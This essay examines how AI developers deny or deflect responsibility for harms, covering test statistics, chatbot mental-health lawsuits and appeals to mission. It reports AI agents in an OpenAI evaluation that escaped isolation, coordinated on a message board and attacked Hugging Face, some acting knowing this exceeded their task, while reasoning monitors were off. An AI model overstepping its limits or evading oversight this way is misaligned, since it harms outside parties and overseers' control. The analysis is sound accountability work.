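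In *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026), OpenAI asked readers to "reserve judgment" on lawsuits about mental health, which was reasonable with respect to what the courts might find. But a developer is denying injury when it treats a claim of harm as disproved because it hasn't been proven.

According to Aarhus University's *New research: AI chatbots may worsen mental illness*, researchers searched the Danish health records of nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients for words such as "chatbot" and found 38 patients whose illness a chatbot seemed to have made worse. A careless press officer could present that 0.07% as the rate of harm, but the search could find a case only if the patient had mentioned the chatbot and a member of staff had written it down. The lead researcher, Søren Dinesen Østergaard, called the 38 cases "the tip of the iceberg", but agreed that the study does not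 prove causation.

### No evidence of harm and evidence of no harm

When a medical study reports that "no serious adverse effects were seen", *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for people who review such studies, recommends asking how thoroughly the researchers looked, how many patients they studied, and for how long. If nobody looked for harm, the lack of reported harm is not evidence of safety. If researchers looked carefully at many cases and found nothing, that is evidence that the harm is absent or rare, and a simple calculation shows how rare.

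Suppose a developer runs n independent test cases before a launch and sees no failures. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p that makes this chance 5%. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* derives the exact bound, p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), for small medical trials. For more than about 30 cases, it is very close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

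If a launch test of 1,000 cases finds no failures, the developer can say with 95% confidence that its product fails in no more than about 0.3% of cases. If each case represents one person's use in a week, and 800 million people use the product, as many as 2.4 million people could encounter a failure every week. If the test covers only conversations about suicide, the same rate applies to the 1.2 million people who show signs of planning it, and the upper limit is 3,600 people a week.

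The bound is an upper limit, and the true rate may be zero. A critic who cited the test as proof that the product fails 2.4 million people a week would be misusing it as badly as a developer who cited it as proof that the product fails nobody. To bring the limit below 100 people a week, the developer would need 24 million test cases without a failure for the whole population, but only 36,000 for the group at risk of suicide. Testing that concentrates on vulnerable users is therefore much more practical.

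The calculation assumes that the cases are independent. If a developer writes 20 scenarios and rewords each one 50 times, the effective number of cases is closer to 20 than to 1,000, and 20 cases without a failure are compatible with a failure rate of about 14%. The calculation also assumes that the developer catches every failure. If its graders catch only half, the bound doubles to 6/n.

Test cases also have to resemble real use. A test with no failures is stronger evidence when the cases are deliberately hard, but short cases may miss problems that take time to develop. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* (Morrin, Au Yeung and colleagues, 2026) describes a minority of users who drift toward delusions or a suicidal crisis over days or weeks, and others who lose sleep or withdraw from people even though no single message looks unsafe.

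Regulators require drug companies to apply the 3/n rule to a suspected side effect that did not appear in trials, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a review of drug-safety methods. AI developers have an advantage because they can often scan most of the conversations people have with their products, and a count of zero is much stronger evidence when it covers nearly everyone. But such a scan cannot show what users did after they closed the app.

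### Average benefit

OpenAI begins its February 2026 mental health update by saying that more than 900 million people use ChatGPT each week to improve their lives, and discusses the lawsuits later. The benefits may well be large. The Danish researchers also found patients who used chatbots constructively, for example to understand their symptoms or to feel less lonely. But neither the number of users nor their approval measures how much they benefit. Sharma and colleagues found that users gave a thumbs-up more often than usual to conversations with moderate or severe potential to distort their beliefs, values or actions.

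Even a well-measured average can hide a badly affected minority. In October 2026 OpenAI released its first report on teenagers' use of ChatGPT, summarized in Geo News' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day* (2026). Readers can learn little from the headline average about the heaviest users, who are probably the ones to worry about. OpenAI also reported that fewer than 2% of teenagers used the chatbot for more than three hours straight.

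When a developer could easily prevent a harm, the useful comparison is between the product with the safeguard and the product without it, not between the harm and the benefits of the whole product. OpenAI made this comparison in May 2026, when it tested short notes that carry warning signs from one conversation into later ones. On hard tests with its default model, the notes improved safe responses in suicide and self-harm cases by 39%. In ordinary chats, users had no meaningful preference between responses with the notes and responses without them. Given those results, hundreds of millions of satisfied users would not have justified leaving the safeguard out, and OpenAI included it.

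### Hypothetical harm

In April 2025 *The Wall Street Journal* reported that its testers had drawn Meta's chatbots into sexual conversations involving minors. Meta called the tests "manufactured" and "hypothetical", according to Dataconomy's *Meta AI caught in unsafe conversations with underage users* (2025), and said that sexual content made up 0.02% of responses to users under 18 over 30 days. A test can show that something is possible without showing how often it happens, so Meta was right to reply with a figure from real use. But 0.02% is one response in 5,000, and if each teenager received 500 responses that month, there would be one sexual response for every ten teenagers.

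Reuters later obtained Meta's internal guidelines, which had allowed its chatbots to flirt and engage in romantic roleplay with children. eWeek's *Meta AI Allowed ‘Romantic or Sensual’ Chats With Children* reported that Meta confirmed the document was authentic, called several sections erroneous and removed them. Because Meta's own rules permitted some of the troubling behavior, "hypothetical" is a poor description of it. The guidelines do not show that the 0.02% figure was wrong, since they forbade describing sexual actions to a child in roleplay.

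OpenAI raised a more specific objection to a similar test. In October 2026 the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* reported that testers had discussed suicide, self-harm and eating disorders on more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent's, and that no alert had reached the parent. OpenAI replied that alerts can take hours to become active after accounts are linked, and that much of the testing may therefore have ended too early. Common Sense Media, the nonprofit behind the test, answered that some accounts had been linked for long enough. Anyone can settle this dispute by linking new accounts, waiting a week and repeating the test. Meta's objection that the testing was "manufactured" can't be settled this way, because it applies in some sense to every outside test.

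### What a claim of low harm has to state

An overseer first needs to know the denominator of the developer's rate. OpenAI's rate for psychosis and mania is seven times higher per user than per message. The overall rate also depends on the mix of uses. Sharma and colleagues found moderate or severe potential for distortion in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in under 1% of those about software, which made up around 40% of all use. A developer could therefore lower its overall rate by attracting more programmers, without making the product safer for lonely people.

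A claim that harm is rare also has to specify how severe the harm is. A response that doesn't fully comply with a developer's guidelines might omit a helpline number or encourage suicide, so a single percentage covering both is not very useful. Sharma and colleagues used four severity levels, from none to severe, and published a description of each.

The developer should say which ages, countries, product versions and dates its count covers. ChatGPT turns on its teen mode based on a user's stated or estimated age. If a report on teenagers covers only the accounts OpenAI has identified as belonging to teenagers, it leaves out teenagers mistaken for adults.

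Finally, the developer should estimate what it would have missed, including failures its detector misses and harm that happens after the conversation. All this can fit into a short paragraph, as in this invented example. In the first week of March, 1.1 million adults in the United States showed explicit signs of suicidal intent while using the current model. Clinicians read a random 5,000 of their conversations, one per person, and found that the model encouraged self-harm in 10. The detector misses about a fifth of such users, and the developer does not know what any of the users did afterwards. An overseer could calculate from this that the model encouraged roughly 2,200 of the people counted that week to harm themselves, and could ask to see the 10 conversations.

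## Denial of responsibility and the blaming of users

A developer denies responsibility by blaming a harm on other people, circumstances or an accident. It denies the victim by blaming the person harmed or disputing their right to complain. A developer that blames a chatbot user for harm the user suffered does both. If the user harmed someone else, blaming the user is only a denial of responsibility.

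Developers are sometimes right to deny responsibility and blame users. Few people would blame the maker of a kitchen knife for a stabbing, and a developer with a billion users will face accusations over harms it did little to cause.

### When shifting the blame is justified

A developer has a good case for denying responsibility if it could not have foreseen or prevented the harm, or if another person's free choice came between its product and the harm. Courts use similar ideas, though the details vary by jurisdiction.

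A developer can foresee a harm without predicting its details. It can know that some users will be in crisis, for example, without knowing which ones or when. Responsibility also depends on what a reasonably careful developer would have found out, because otherwise a company could avoid responsibility by not looking for harms.

Preventing misuse depends on the burden a developer will accept as well as on what is technically possible. A developer may be right that no filter would have caught a particular request, but it may have had other options, such as delaying the release or having someone monitor the system.

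A user's free choice does most to reduce the developer's responsibility when an informed adult deliberately does something the developer tried to stop. It does less when the user is a child or in a crisis, or when the product helped shape the choice. A developer that expected the choice and could easily have blocked it still bears some blame.

Responsibility can also be shared. A developer may be quite right that a user behaved badly, and its own conduct would still need examining.

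A lawsuit over the April 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University alleges that ChatGPT encouraged the gunman. In its defense, OpenAI pointed to the gunman's own choice. It also told a federal court that it could not have known what he planned and had no duty to give a warning that might have prevented the shooting, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. British Columbia has sued OpenAI over a school shooting there, alleging that the company failed to report the shooter's violent activity on ChatGPT, according to The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026). If OpenAI's staff had seen that activity, the company could hardly say that it had no way of knowing about the danger.

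Developers also use general warnings to shift responsibility to users before anyone is harmed. *How Shifting Responsibility for AI Harms Undermines Democratic Accountability* (Maitra, Lang and Hernández Jurado, 2025) criticizes the small notice under ChatGPT's text box, which warns that the chatbot can make mistakes and tells users to check important information. The paper argues that such notices leave users to do the checking, while the product's confident tone discourages them from doing it. xAI's warnings to people who make illegal images with its chatbot Grok also emphasize the user's responsibility. Maitra and colleagues accept that users bear some responsibility, giving the example of lawyers whom courts have punished for citing cases that an AI invented. A warning is a good safeguard if people can act on it, as a lawyer can by looking up a case, but a poor one if the people most at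 risk are the least able to follow it.

### OpenAI's answer to the Raine family

In August 2025, the family of Adam Raine, who died by suicide at 16, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. In its answer, filed on November 25, OpenAI attributed the harm to his "misuse, unauthorized use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use of ChatGPT" (Lawler, 2025, *OpenAI denies liability in teen suicide lawsuit, cites ‘misuse’ of ChatGPT*). The company cited its terms of use, which forbid teenagers to use ChatGPT without a parent's or guardian's consent and forbid anyone to bypass its safeguards or use it for self-harm. It also argued that the family's claims were blocked by Section 230, a federal law that protects online services from liability for content that others provide.

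OpenAI also disputed causation. In its filing, quoted in Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide*, the company said that ChatGPT had directed the teenager to "crisis resources and trusted individuals more than 100 times". It also said he had told the chatbot that he had had suicidal thoughts for several years before using it, and that people he had turned to for help had ignored him.

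The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, called the filing "disturbing". He said OpenAI was trying to find fault in everyone else and was accusing Adam of breaking its terms by using ChatGPT the way OpenAI had programmed it to act. According to Stocktwits' *OpenAI Pushes Back In Teen Suicide Lawsuit*, he added that ChatGPT had discouraged Adam from telling his parents about his suicidal thoughts, and that OpenAI had no explanation for ChatGPT's responses in the last hours of Adam's life. The family also accuses OpenAI of releasing GPT-4o, the model Adam used, despite concerns about its safety and its tendency to flatter users, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI rejects ChatGPT's blame for teen's suicide*.

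The filing's least convincing claim is that the use was "unforeseeable," because a company that forbids a use in its terms, or trains its chatbot to respond to it with crisis resources, has foreseen it. A month before the filing, OpenAI published an estimate of how many users show signs of suicidal planning, but this was after Adam's death, so it doesn't establish what the company knew while he was alive.

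The 100 referrals support both sides. They are evidence that a safeguard worked many times, and a jury could reasonably give them weight. But each referral may also mean that the system had detected a possible risk, and the more often it did, the more OpenAI needs to explain why nothing stronger followed. The count also leaves out what ChatGPT wrote between the referrals, which is the family's main complaint.

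After the family sued, OpenAI announced parental controls, including alerts to parents when a teenager may be in distress. This suggests that such controls were feasible earlier, though not that they would have saved him. American courts generally don't let plaintiffs use a later safety improvement to prove a company was at fault, because that would discourage improvements. Overseers have the same reason to be careful with this evidence.

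It is also questionable whether a 16-year-old in crisis was choosing freely enough to relieve others of responsibility. If ChatGPT did discourage him from confiding in his parents, it influenced the choice that OpenAI's defense relies on. But his history of suicidal thoughts is relevant to what caused his death, and OpenAI could not answer the lawsuit properly without mentioning it, however painful that was for the family.

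The argument that a user who died had broken the terms of use comes closest to denial of the victim. Whether he broke them has little bearing on what caused his death, but the argument implies that his family has less right to complain. It would be stronger if the company checked users' ages and asked for a parent's consent, and much weaker if a teenager could click past the terms.

### What the filing shows about OpenAI's reasoning

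Like most pleadings, OpenAI's answer is weak evidence of whether its managers blamed Adam Raine for his death or of why they released GPT-4o. A defendant in an American court usually has to raise its defenses in its answer or risk losing them, which probably explains the "and/or" in OpenAI's list.

OpenAI published a post about the case on the same day, *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025). The post expressed sympathy for the family, said the company's response included "difficult facts" about Adam's mental health and circumstances, and argued that the complaint quoted his chats selectively. It doesn't mention misuse or the terms of use. This is some evidence that the misuse argument was a legal position OpenAI did not want to defend in public, though the company might also have left it out because it sounds callous.

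An overseer can learn more by comparing the filing with OpenAI's Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave. Edelson says that OpenAI twice changed the spec to require ChatGPT to engage in discussions of self-harm. Such a rule can be reasonable, since a chatbot that ends the conversation may leave a suicidal person with nobody to talk to. But if OpenAI designed ChatGPT to continue these conversations, it is hard to see how a user misused it by having them. The misuse defense would then have to rest on something else he did, such as deliberately getting around the safeguards, which OpenAI also alleges.

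The full chat transcripts would help settle several of these questions. OpenAI gave them to the court under seal and said in December 2025 that the family had chosen to keep only part of them sealed.

No court appears to have decided yet whether ChatGPT contributed to Adam Raine's death. In February 2026 Judge Stephen M. Murphy of the San Francisco Superior Court granted a petition to coordinate 12 lawsuits against OpenAI and paused them until a trial judge took over, according to MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026). The court's order in *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) lists the Raine suit. Later that month OpenAI said the plaintiffs' lawyers planned to add more cases. More suits followed elsewhere. In *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, Bernard and Hendrix (2026) counted eight by state attorneys general and five by private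 plaintiffs in one week of October.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. Agents are AI systems that use software tools to carry out tasks with little human direction. OpenAI was measuring how well these agents could find and exploit security flaws, and they were supposed to stay isolated from the internet and from one another.

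There was no outside user to blame. Other researchers had built the test, a published benchmark called ExploitGym, but OpenAI had trained the models, run its own version of the test and chosen the safeguards. The dispute is therefore about whether the attack was an accident that a careful developer could have avoided. The dates in the table show what people at OpenAI knew before the attack. The table combines OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) with two news reports on the company's longer technical report, Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) and Forlini's *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026).

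| Date in 2026 | Event | What OpenAI's staff knew |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | Agents communicate on an improvised message board and reach the internet without permission | One internal team noticed |
| June 27 | A monitoring tool flags suspicious activity | On-call staff traced it to the message board and let the test continue |
| July 5 | After an outage, the security team opens an incident and closes some gaps | Leaders of the response did not know about the message board |
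| July 8 | Agents in the restarted tests regain contact and internet access | Apparently nobody noticed |
| July 11–13 | The attack on Hugging Face reaches its peak | Nobody knew |
| July 16–17 | Hugging Face announces a breach, and OpenAI asks, as a customer, whether its data is affected | OpenAI did not know that its own agents were responsible |
| July 19–20 | A new alert leads OpenAI to the agents' activity | OpenAI connected its agents to the breach and said so publicly on July 21 |

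OpenAI accepted a good deal of responsibility. It wrote that the incident "should never have occurred", that it had missed early signs, and that weaknesses in how it escalated warnings had contributed. In the technical report, as quoted by Axios, it wrote that some of those early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", but in the blog post of the same day it wrote that they "should have". By writing "should", OpenAI conceded that it fell short of a standard, not only that prevention was possible. The difference could matter legally, though it may only be the result of different people drafting the documents.

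METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, investigated the agents' behavior. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had used the message board and about 700 had joined the attack. Some agents wrote in their reasoning that the attack fell outside their assigned task, then took part anyway.

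OpenAI defined the period the investigators could examine, and its own investigation, its planned remedies and the earlier incidents in training were outside their scope. It could also redact non-public information, although Wijk and colleagues said that, except where noted, the redactions removed nothing important to their conclusions. They took no payment but accepted about $400,000 of free computing credits, and they acknowledged that wanting to keep companies willing to invite investigators had influenced some of their edits. Their report is good evidence that the agents were acting against instructions, but they did not examine whether OpenAI was negligent. OpenAI later cited the report as part of its "extensive and transparent effort" to address the problem, which is fair as long as the report isn't taken as an outside judgment of the company's decisions.

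California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued on November 16 under the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. It also alleges that OpenAI had assured the public that it monitored its models and tested them in secure conditions. If so, the attorney general is holding OpenAI to a norm it professed.

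Some of the complaint's allegations are imprecise. It alleges that OpenAI "ignored or missed" warning signs, but ignoring a warning is much worse than missing it. It also claims that OpenAI said it learned of its loss of control only after Hugging Face informed it of the attack. OpenAI's published account instead attributes the discovery to an internal alert on July 19, three days after Hugging Face's public announcement.

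### Could OpenAI have foreseen and prevented it?

Experts who follow these systems closely evidently did not expect hundreds of agents to cooperate in an attack like this. According to CyberScoop, OpenAI's technical report describes the attack as the first known case of a group of AI agents attacking someone without authorization. One of the outside investigators titled a personal post about it *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*.

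OpenAI needed to foresee only that agents in its tests might get out and misuse outside systems, not that hundreds of them would cooperate. Agents had already reached the internet without permission in May, so this general kind of harm was foreseeable by June at the latest. "Entirely foreseeable" is an exaggeration, though, if it covers the scale of the attack.

One team had seen the message board in May and on-call staff had traced an alert to it in June, yet the people who led the response in July did not know about it. Each group may have acted reasonably on what it knew, but a company can't use that as an excuse, because it decides how its teams share warnings.

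OpenAI had a partial defense for failing to keep the agents isolated. They used previously unknown flaws in third-party software, so even careful preparation might not have contained them. OpenAI also had a legitimate reason to weaken the safeguards that make a model refuse tasks. The tests are meant to show how dangerous a model could be, and a model that refuses to attempt them would look safer than it is. That reason doesn't apply to monitoring, which can run without affecting the result, but OpenAI's system for monitoring agents' written reasoning was not running on these tests.

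OpenAI says this system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. The claim is more credible because it counts against the company, but it refers to the version in use by late August. OpenAI had improved its monitors during the investigation, using what it learned from the attack, so the version available in early July might have done worse.

Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) also reports an allegation that OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27. To interpret the figure, an overseer would need to know what OpenAI counted as a loss of control and when it discovered each case. If staff knew of dozens before July, the attack was foreseeable. If they found most of them afterwards in old records,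 the number is evidence of poor monitoring but not of what anyone knew at the time. The complaint accuses OpenAI of refusing to give detailed information about all the incidents, and that information would help determine whether the attack was foreseeable.

### "Every major AI lab"

OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit seemed to target OpenAI alone for a problem that "every major AI lab" had identified. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) and The Straits Times both carried the statement. It has some support, since Axios reported that Anthropic and Meta had both said, in the weeks after the attack, that their models had also hacked real systems during pre-release testing. With OpenAI, that makes three major developers, not "every" one. The statement is also vague about what the other labs identified, and recognizing that agents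 can disobey instructions is different from having hundreds of them attack another company.

The reply doesn't excuse OpenAI, even if it is completely true. It resembles the claim of normalcy, the defense that everyone does it, which wouldn't get a speeding driver out of a fine. The reply may even weaken OpenAI's position, because if every major developer had identified the problem before July, OpenAI had more reason to expect it. If they identified it only after the attack, the reply doesn't do much to show whether OpenAI could have foreseen the problem.

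The information is still useful, because a problem that occurs at several careful companies probably has causes that no single company can fix. A legislator who learns this might prefer industry-wide rules to a lawsuit against one firm. OpenAI said in the same statement that it wants safety standards for the entire industry. The reply could also support a complaint of unfair treatment if California had ignored equally serious attacks by other companies' agents, but OpenAI would have to show that those incidents were comparable in damage, warning signs and response.

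### "Rogue" AI

Many news reports said that OpenAI's agents had gone "rogue". The attorney general objects to the word, and says that press coverage and OpenAI's "self-serving statements" evoked science fiction about rogue systems when the real cause was the company's decision to test dangerous models without proper oversight. OpenAI doesn't use the word in its post of August 26, where it describes the models as "misaligned" and says they took "dangerous actions that no human directed".

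The word "rogue" fits when a system pursues an aim that its developer neither gave it nor wanted, and the developer can't stop it or doesn't know. Much of this was true in July. The agents left their assigned task, some of them noted that they had no authority for what they were doing, and OpenAI did not learn of the attack for about a week. An overseer needs to know this because a loss of control calls for a different remedy than an employee ordering a hack. The attorney general's own phrase, "OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face", makes it sound as if the company had ordered one. A coalition of 15 states also used loose wording, at least as the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* presents it. The announcement says that OpenAI "released" the experimental model, which was for internal use only.

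The word "rogue" shifts blame when someone uses it to answer a question about the developer's decisions. For example, "the agents went rogue" does not explain why the tests continued after June 27. Companies have similarly long blamed misconduct on a single rogue employee, and critics have long replied by asking who hired, trained and supervised that person.

Calling the agents "rogue" implies that they departed from what they had learned. OpenAI found that during one training run agents increasingly probed the limits of their environment, and that training sometimes rewarded them for it. The company believes this may have contributed to the later behavior. If it did, the agents were partly doing what their training had taught them, although nobody at OpenAI intended it.

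A simple check is to rewrite a sentence with the developer as its subject. "Agents escaped from a test" becomes "OpenAI restarted a test from which agents had already escaped, without running its reasoning monitors on it". Both sentences are accurate, and a full account needs both. OpenAI (2026) titled its first notice "OpenAI and Hugging Face partner to address security incident during model evaluation", which omits that OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face's systems. The companies were cooperating, and Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, praised OpenAI's collaboration. OpenAI did not blame Hugging Face for weak security, so this was not denial of the victim.

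The "rogue" argument has limited legal value in California. Lotz (2026), in *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*, notes that Governor Gavin Newsom signed a law in 2025 that prevents defendants from escaping liability by arguing that an AI acted on its own. Her article covers a separate suit in which Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, a public interest group, argues that "OpenAI is responsible for the conduct of its agents". A developer can still argue that it took reasonable care, which is a better question for a court than whether the software acted on its own.

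The outside investigation did not cover OpenAI's decisions, so a further one may be necessary. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR thinks such investigations should establish which safeguards were active, whether particular training runs had reinforced the behavior, and whether the developer's planned remedies would address the causes. METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months.

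### How individual developers see their responsibility

Company statements don't reveal how the people who build these systems think about responsibility. The best evidence comes from health care, where some developers build software that learns from patient data to predict outcomes such as serious illness. In *Developer Perspectives on Potential Harms of Machine Learning Predictive Analytics*, Nichol, Sankar and colleagues (2023) explained that these developers' views matter because regulation in the field seems to be moving toward process rules that rely heavily on developers to regulate themselves, which works only if developers accept that preventing harm is part of their job.

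In a companion study, the same group held 40 semi-structured interviews with developers of such software in the United States. In 28 of them, the developer said something that indicated moral engagement. Most of these statements showed only awareness of a moral issue. Fewer went further, for example by accepting responsibility, dealing with a conflict of interest or seeing an opportunity to act. The researchers also identified eight kinds of moral disengagement, Bandura's term for the ways people keep their moral standards inactive. Some played down the potential harm, and others deflected personal responsibility for preventing it.

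Forty interviews can show what kinds of reasoning exist, but the 70% figure is not a reliable estimate for all health-care developers, let alone for people at companies like OpenAI. The study also did not test whether developers who deflected responsibility built more harmful products. Some of these developers may have been right that someone else controlled the risk, such as a data scientist who has no say in how a hospital uses a prediction. This becomes a problem when the hospital says the same about the data scientist and each is partly right.

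Distance from patients may be one reason developers deflect responsibility. *Machine learning for precision medicine* reports on group exercises in which developers designed a hypothetical health-care tool. In the earlier tasks, they talked about patients mainly in terms of the data their care produced. When the last task asked them to imagine being the patient, they began to say "I". Sykes and Matza described the absent or abstract victim as a weaker form of denial of the victim, and patients who appear only as data fit that description well. Some developers said the exercise might change how they work, but the study did not measure whether they later built safer software.

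Organizations can also make responsibility harder to deflect by assigning it in advance. After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI introduced clearer rules on who must respond to a warning and who can stop a test. For the most severe alerts, staff now have 30 minutes to show that the alert is false, and if they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. If this rule had existed in June and the alert had counted as severe, the on-call staff would have needed evidence that it was false to let the test continue. An overseer can check whether the rule works by asking for the log of severe alerts and when staff paused each test.

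## Appeals to mission, progress and national security

A developer can admit both the harm and its own part in it but argue that something more important was at stake. This technique is called the appeal to higher loyalties, and AI companies that use it usually cite their mission, scientific progress or national security.

These causes can be good reasons for a release. A surgeon who offers a dangerous operation because it saves more patients than it kills also puts a higher cause ahead of the norm against causing harm, but she can say what death rate would make her stop. When people weigh harms against benefits, enough harm would reverse the decision. If a company names only the cause, nobody can tell what would count against the release.

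A very large cause can also make a small contribution look large. Suppose a cause would save 10 million lives if it succeeded, and one release raises the chance of success by one in a million. The expected benefit of the release is 10 lives, so releasing it would be a mistake if it were likely to cause 11 deaths. A company that writes only about the importance of the cause leaves out how much the release would contribute to it. Developers can rarely calculate either the value of the cause or the release's contribution, but they can say what kind of event or test result would make them withdraw the product.

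### The argument in five premises

A complete argument from a higher cause needs five premises. The table illustrates them with an invented developer that wants to give vetted laboratories a protein-design model. The model could speed up work on vaccines, but it might also help someone make a toxin.

| Premise | Support the developer might offer |
|---|---|
| The cause is very valuable | A vaccine against the target disease would save about 50,000 lives a year |
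| This deployment advances it | In a trial, laboratories with the model found promising candidates in half the usual time |
| No less harmful route would serve | A version trained without data on toxins was useless for designing vaccines |
| The gain exceeds the harm | The developer estimates how likely misuse is and how many people it could hurt, and will withdraw the model if a laboratory loses control of its copy |
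| The arrangement is fair to those who bear the risk | Health agencies in the affected countries approved the plan, and the developer has set aside money for victims |

Fairness needs its own premise because a gain can exceed a harm in total even though different people receive them.

Companies tend to write at length about the value of the cause but only assert that the deployment advances it. They often list safeguards, which reduce the harm, but the list doesn't show how much harm remains or how much would be too much. They usually say the least about alternatives and about the people who bear the risk. They may still have considered these things, since a launch post is short and the analysis may be in an internal memo, which an overseer can request.

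A deployment may still wrong people even when the argument for it is complete. *Dirty Harry Problem* (Klockars, 1985) discusses police who can achieve a clearly good end only by unconstitutional means, and concludes that attempts to justify those means inevitably fail. Some philosophers think that a very good end, such as averting a catastrophe, can require an act that is still wrong, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of Dirty Hands*. Someone who takes that view is not neutralizing, because they don't use the good end to excuse their guilt. A developer that took that view would say whom its release wrongs and what the developer owes them.

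### OpenAI's mission and Sora 2

On September 30, 2025, OpenAI released Sora 2, a model that generates video with sound, and a social app that let people put themselves and their friends into the videos. In *Sora 2 is here* (2025), OpenAI called the model a significant step toward robots and "world simulators", meaning AI systems that model how the physical world behaves, which it said would "accelerate the arc of human progress". It added that, in keeping with its mission, "it is important that humanity benefits from these models as they are developed".

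Besides appealing to a cause, OpenAI acknowledged worries about addiction and isolation and said it was not optimizing the app's feed for time spent. It capped how many videos teenagers would see in a day and let people revoke permission to use their likeness. It also began with invited users in the United States and Canada, which is less harmful than opening the app to everyone at once.

The premise that the deployment advances the cause is the hardest to accept. A better video model may well help researchers build robots, but it is less clear how a feed of short videos would. Zeff (2025), in *OpenAI staff grapples with the company's social media push*, reported that several current and former OpenAI researchers seemed torn over how the app fitted the mission. OpenAI could reply that people having fun itself benefits humanity, which is true, but this is a much smaller cause than the progress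 of civilization and would justify much less harm.

The people at risk were often not users. In November the consumer group Public Citizen demanded that OpenAI withdraw the model. Its *Urgent Demand for the Immediate Withdrawal of Sora 2 Video Generation Model* (2025) describes fake videos of living people who had not consented, including the actor Bryan Cranston, and of dead celebrities whose estates had to complain before OpenAI paused such videos. OpenAI had listed consent to the use of a person's likeness among the safety issues it had addressed, so critics were holding it to a norm it professed.

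Public Citizen's letter has a similar gap. It asserts that the risks "far outweigh" the benefits without estimating either, and demands "guarantees" against profound social risks before any release, which no developer could give. Its specific evidence is more useful, such as a test by NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sources, in which Sora 2 produced convincing news-style videos for 16 of 20 false claims.

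OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, came closer to stating a limit in *Sora 2*, a post about the same launch on his personal blog. He wrote that most users, looking back over six months, should feel that their lives were better for using the app. If they did not, OpenAI would make significant changes, and if those failed it would discontinue the service. Few launch statements include a real stop condition. But this one counts only users, so it ignores people who appear in videos against their will. The app would also meet the standard if 51% of users were better off and the other 49% were much worse off.

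OpenAI announced in March 2026, almost six months after the launch, that it was closing Sora. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI says it’s pulling the plug on Sora* (2026) links the decision to a report of declining interest in the product. An overseer would need to see whether OpenAI surveyed its users, and what they answered, to find out whether Altman's condition played any part.

### Google and scientific progress

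On February 4, 2025, Google revised its 2018 AI principles and removed its pledges not to develop AI for weapons or for surveillance that violates international norms. It explained the revision in a post, *Responsible AI*, that opens with "AI-enabled breakthroughs in biology, health research, and neuroscience". In the first of the new principles, Google commits to AI that will "enable scientific breakthroughs" and help with humanity's biggest challenges.

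Google was already doing medical research while the pledges were in force, and it did not explain how the pledges had held that research back. Few people would dispute the value of the research, and Google's work in biology may justify a great deal of AI development, but not every decision Google makes about AI.

Google's other cause fits the decision better. It wrote that there was a global competition for AI leadership and that "democracies should lead in AI development". A pledge against weapons work limits what a company can do for a democracy's armed forces, so dropping the pledge could plausibly serve this cause. Google also had a reasonable case for judging each project on its merits instead of excluding whole categories in advance, because AI had become a general-purpose technology and governments and international bodies had published their own standards since 2018.

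Google said it would do this by "carefully assessing whether the benefits substantially outweigh potential risks". "Substantially" sets a stricter test than requiring benefits merely to exceed risks, but Google didn't explain in the post how it would measure either one, who would decide, or which projects would fail. It also didn't mention that it had removed the pledges. According to an AFP report carried by Fortune (2025), when AFP asked about the change, a Google spokesperson referred it to a blog post that didn't mention the pledges either. Readers could have judged Google's argument if it had named the pledges and explained why each no longer made sense.

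### National security and military contracts

A year later, the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, was pressing AI companies to let it use their models for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused. On February 26, 2026, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026). The statement opens with a strong appeal to a higher cause, the "existential importance" of using AI to defend democracies and defeat their autocratic adversaries. Amodei gave this as the reason Anthropic had put its model Claude on classified networks, where the department used it for intelligence analysis, operational planning and cyber operations.

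Amodei then wrote that the cause did not justify mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets with no human involved. He objected to the weapons partly because current AI is too unreliable for them, so better reliability and proper oversight could change his mind. He also supported a premise that companies usually skip, the one about less harmful routes. He wrote that, to Anthropic's knowledge, the two exceptions had not slowed the armed forces' adoption of its models. If that is right, the department could have most of the benefit without the two uses that worried him most.

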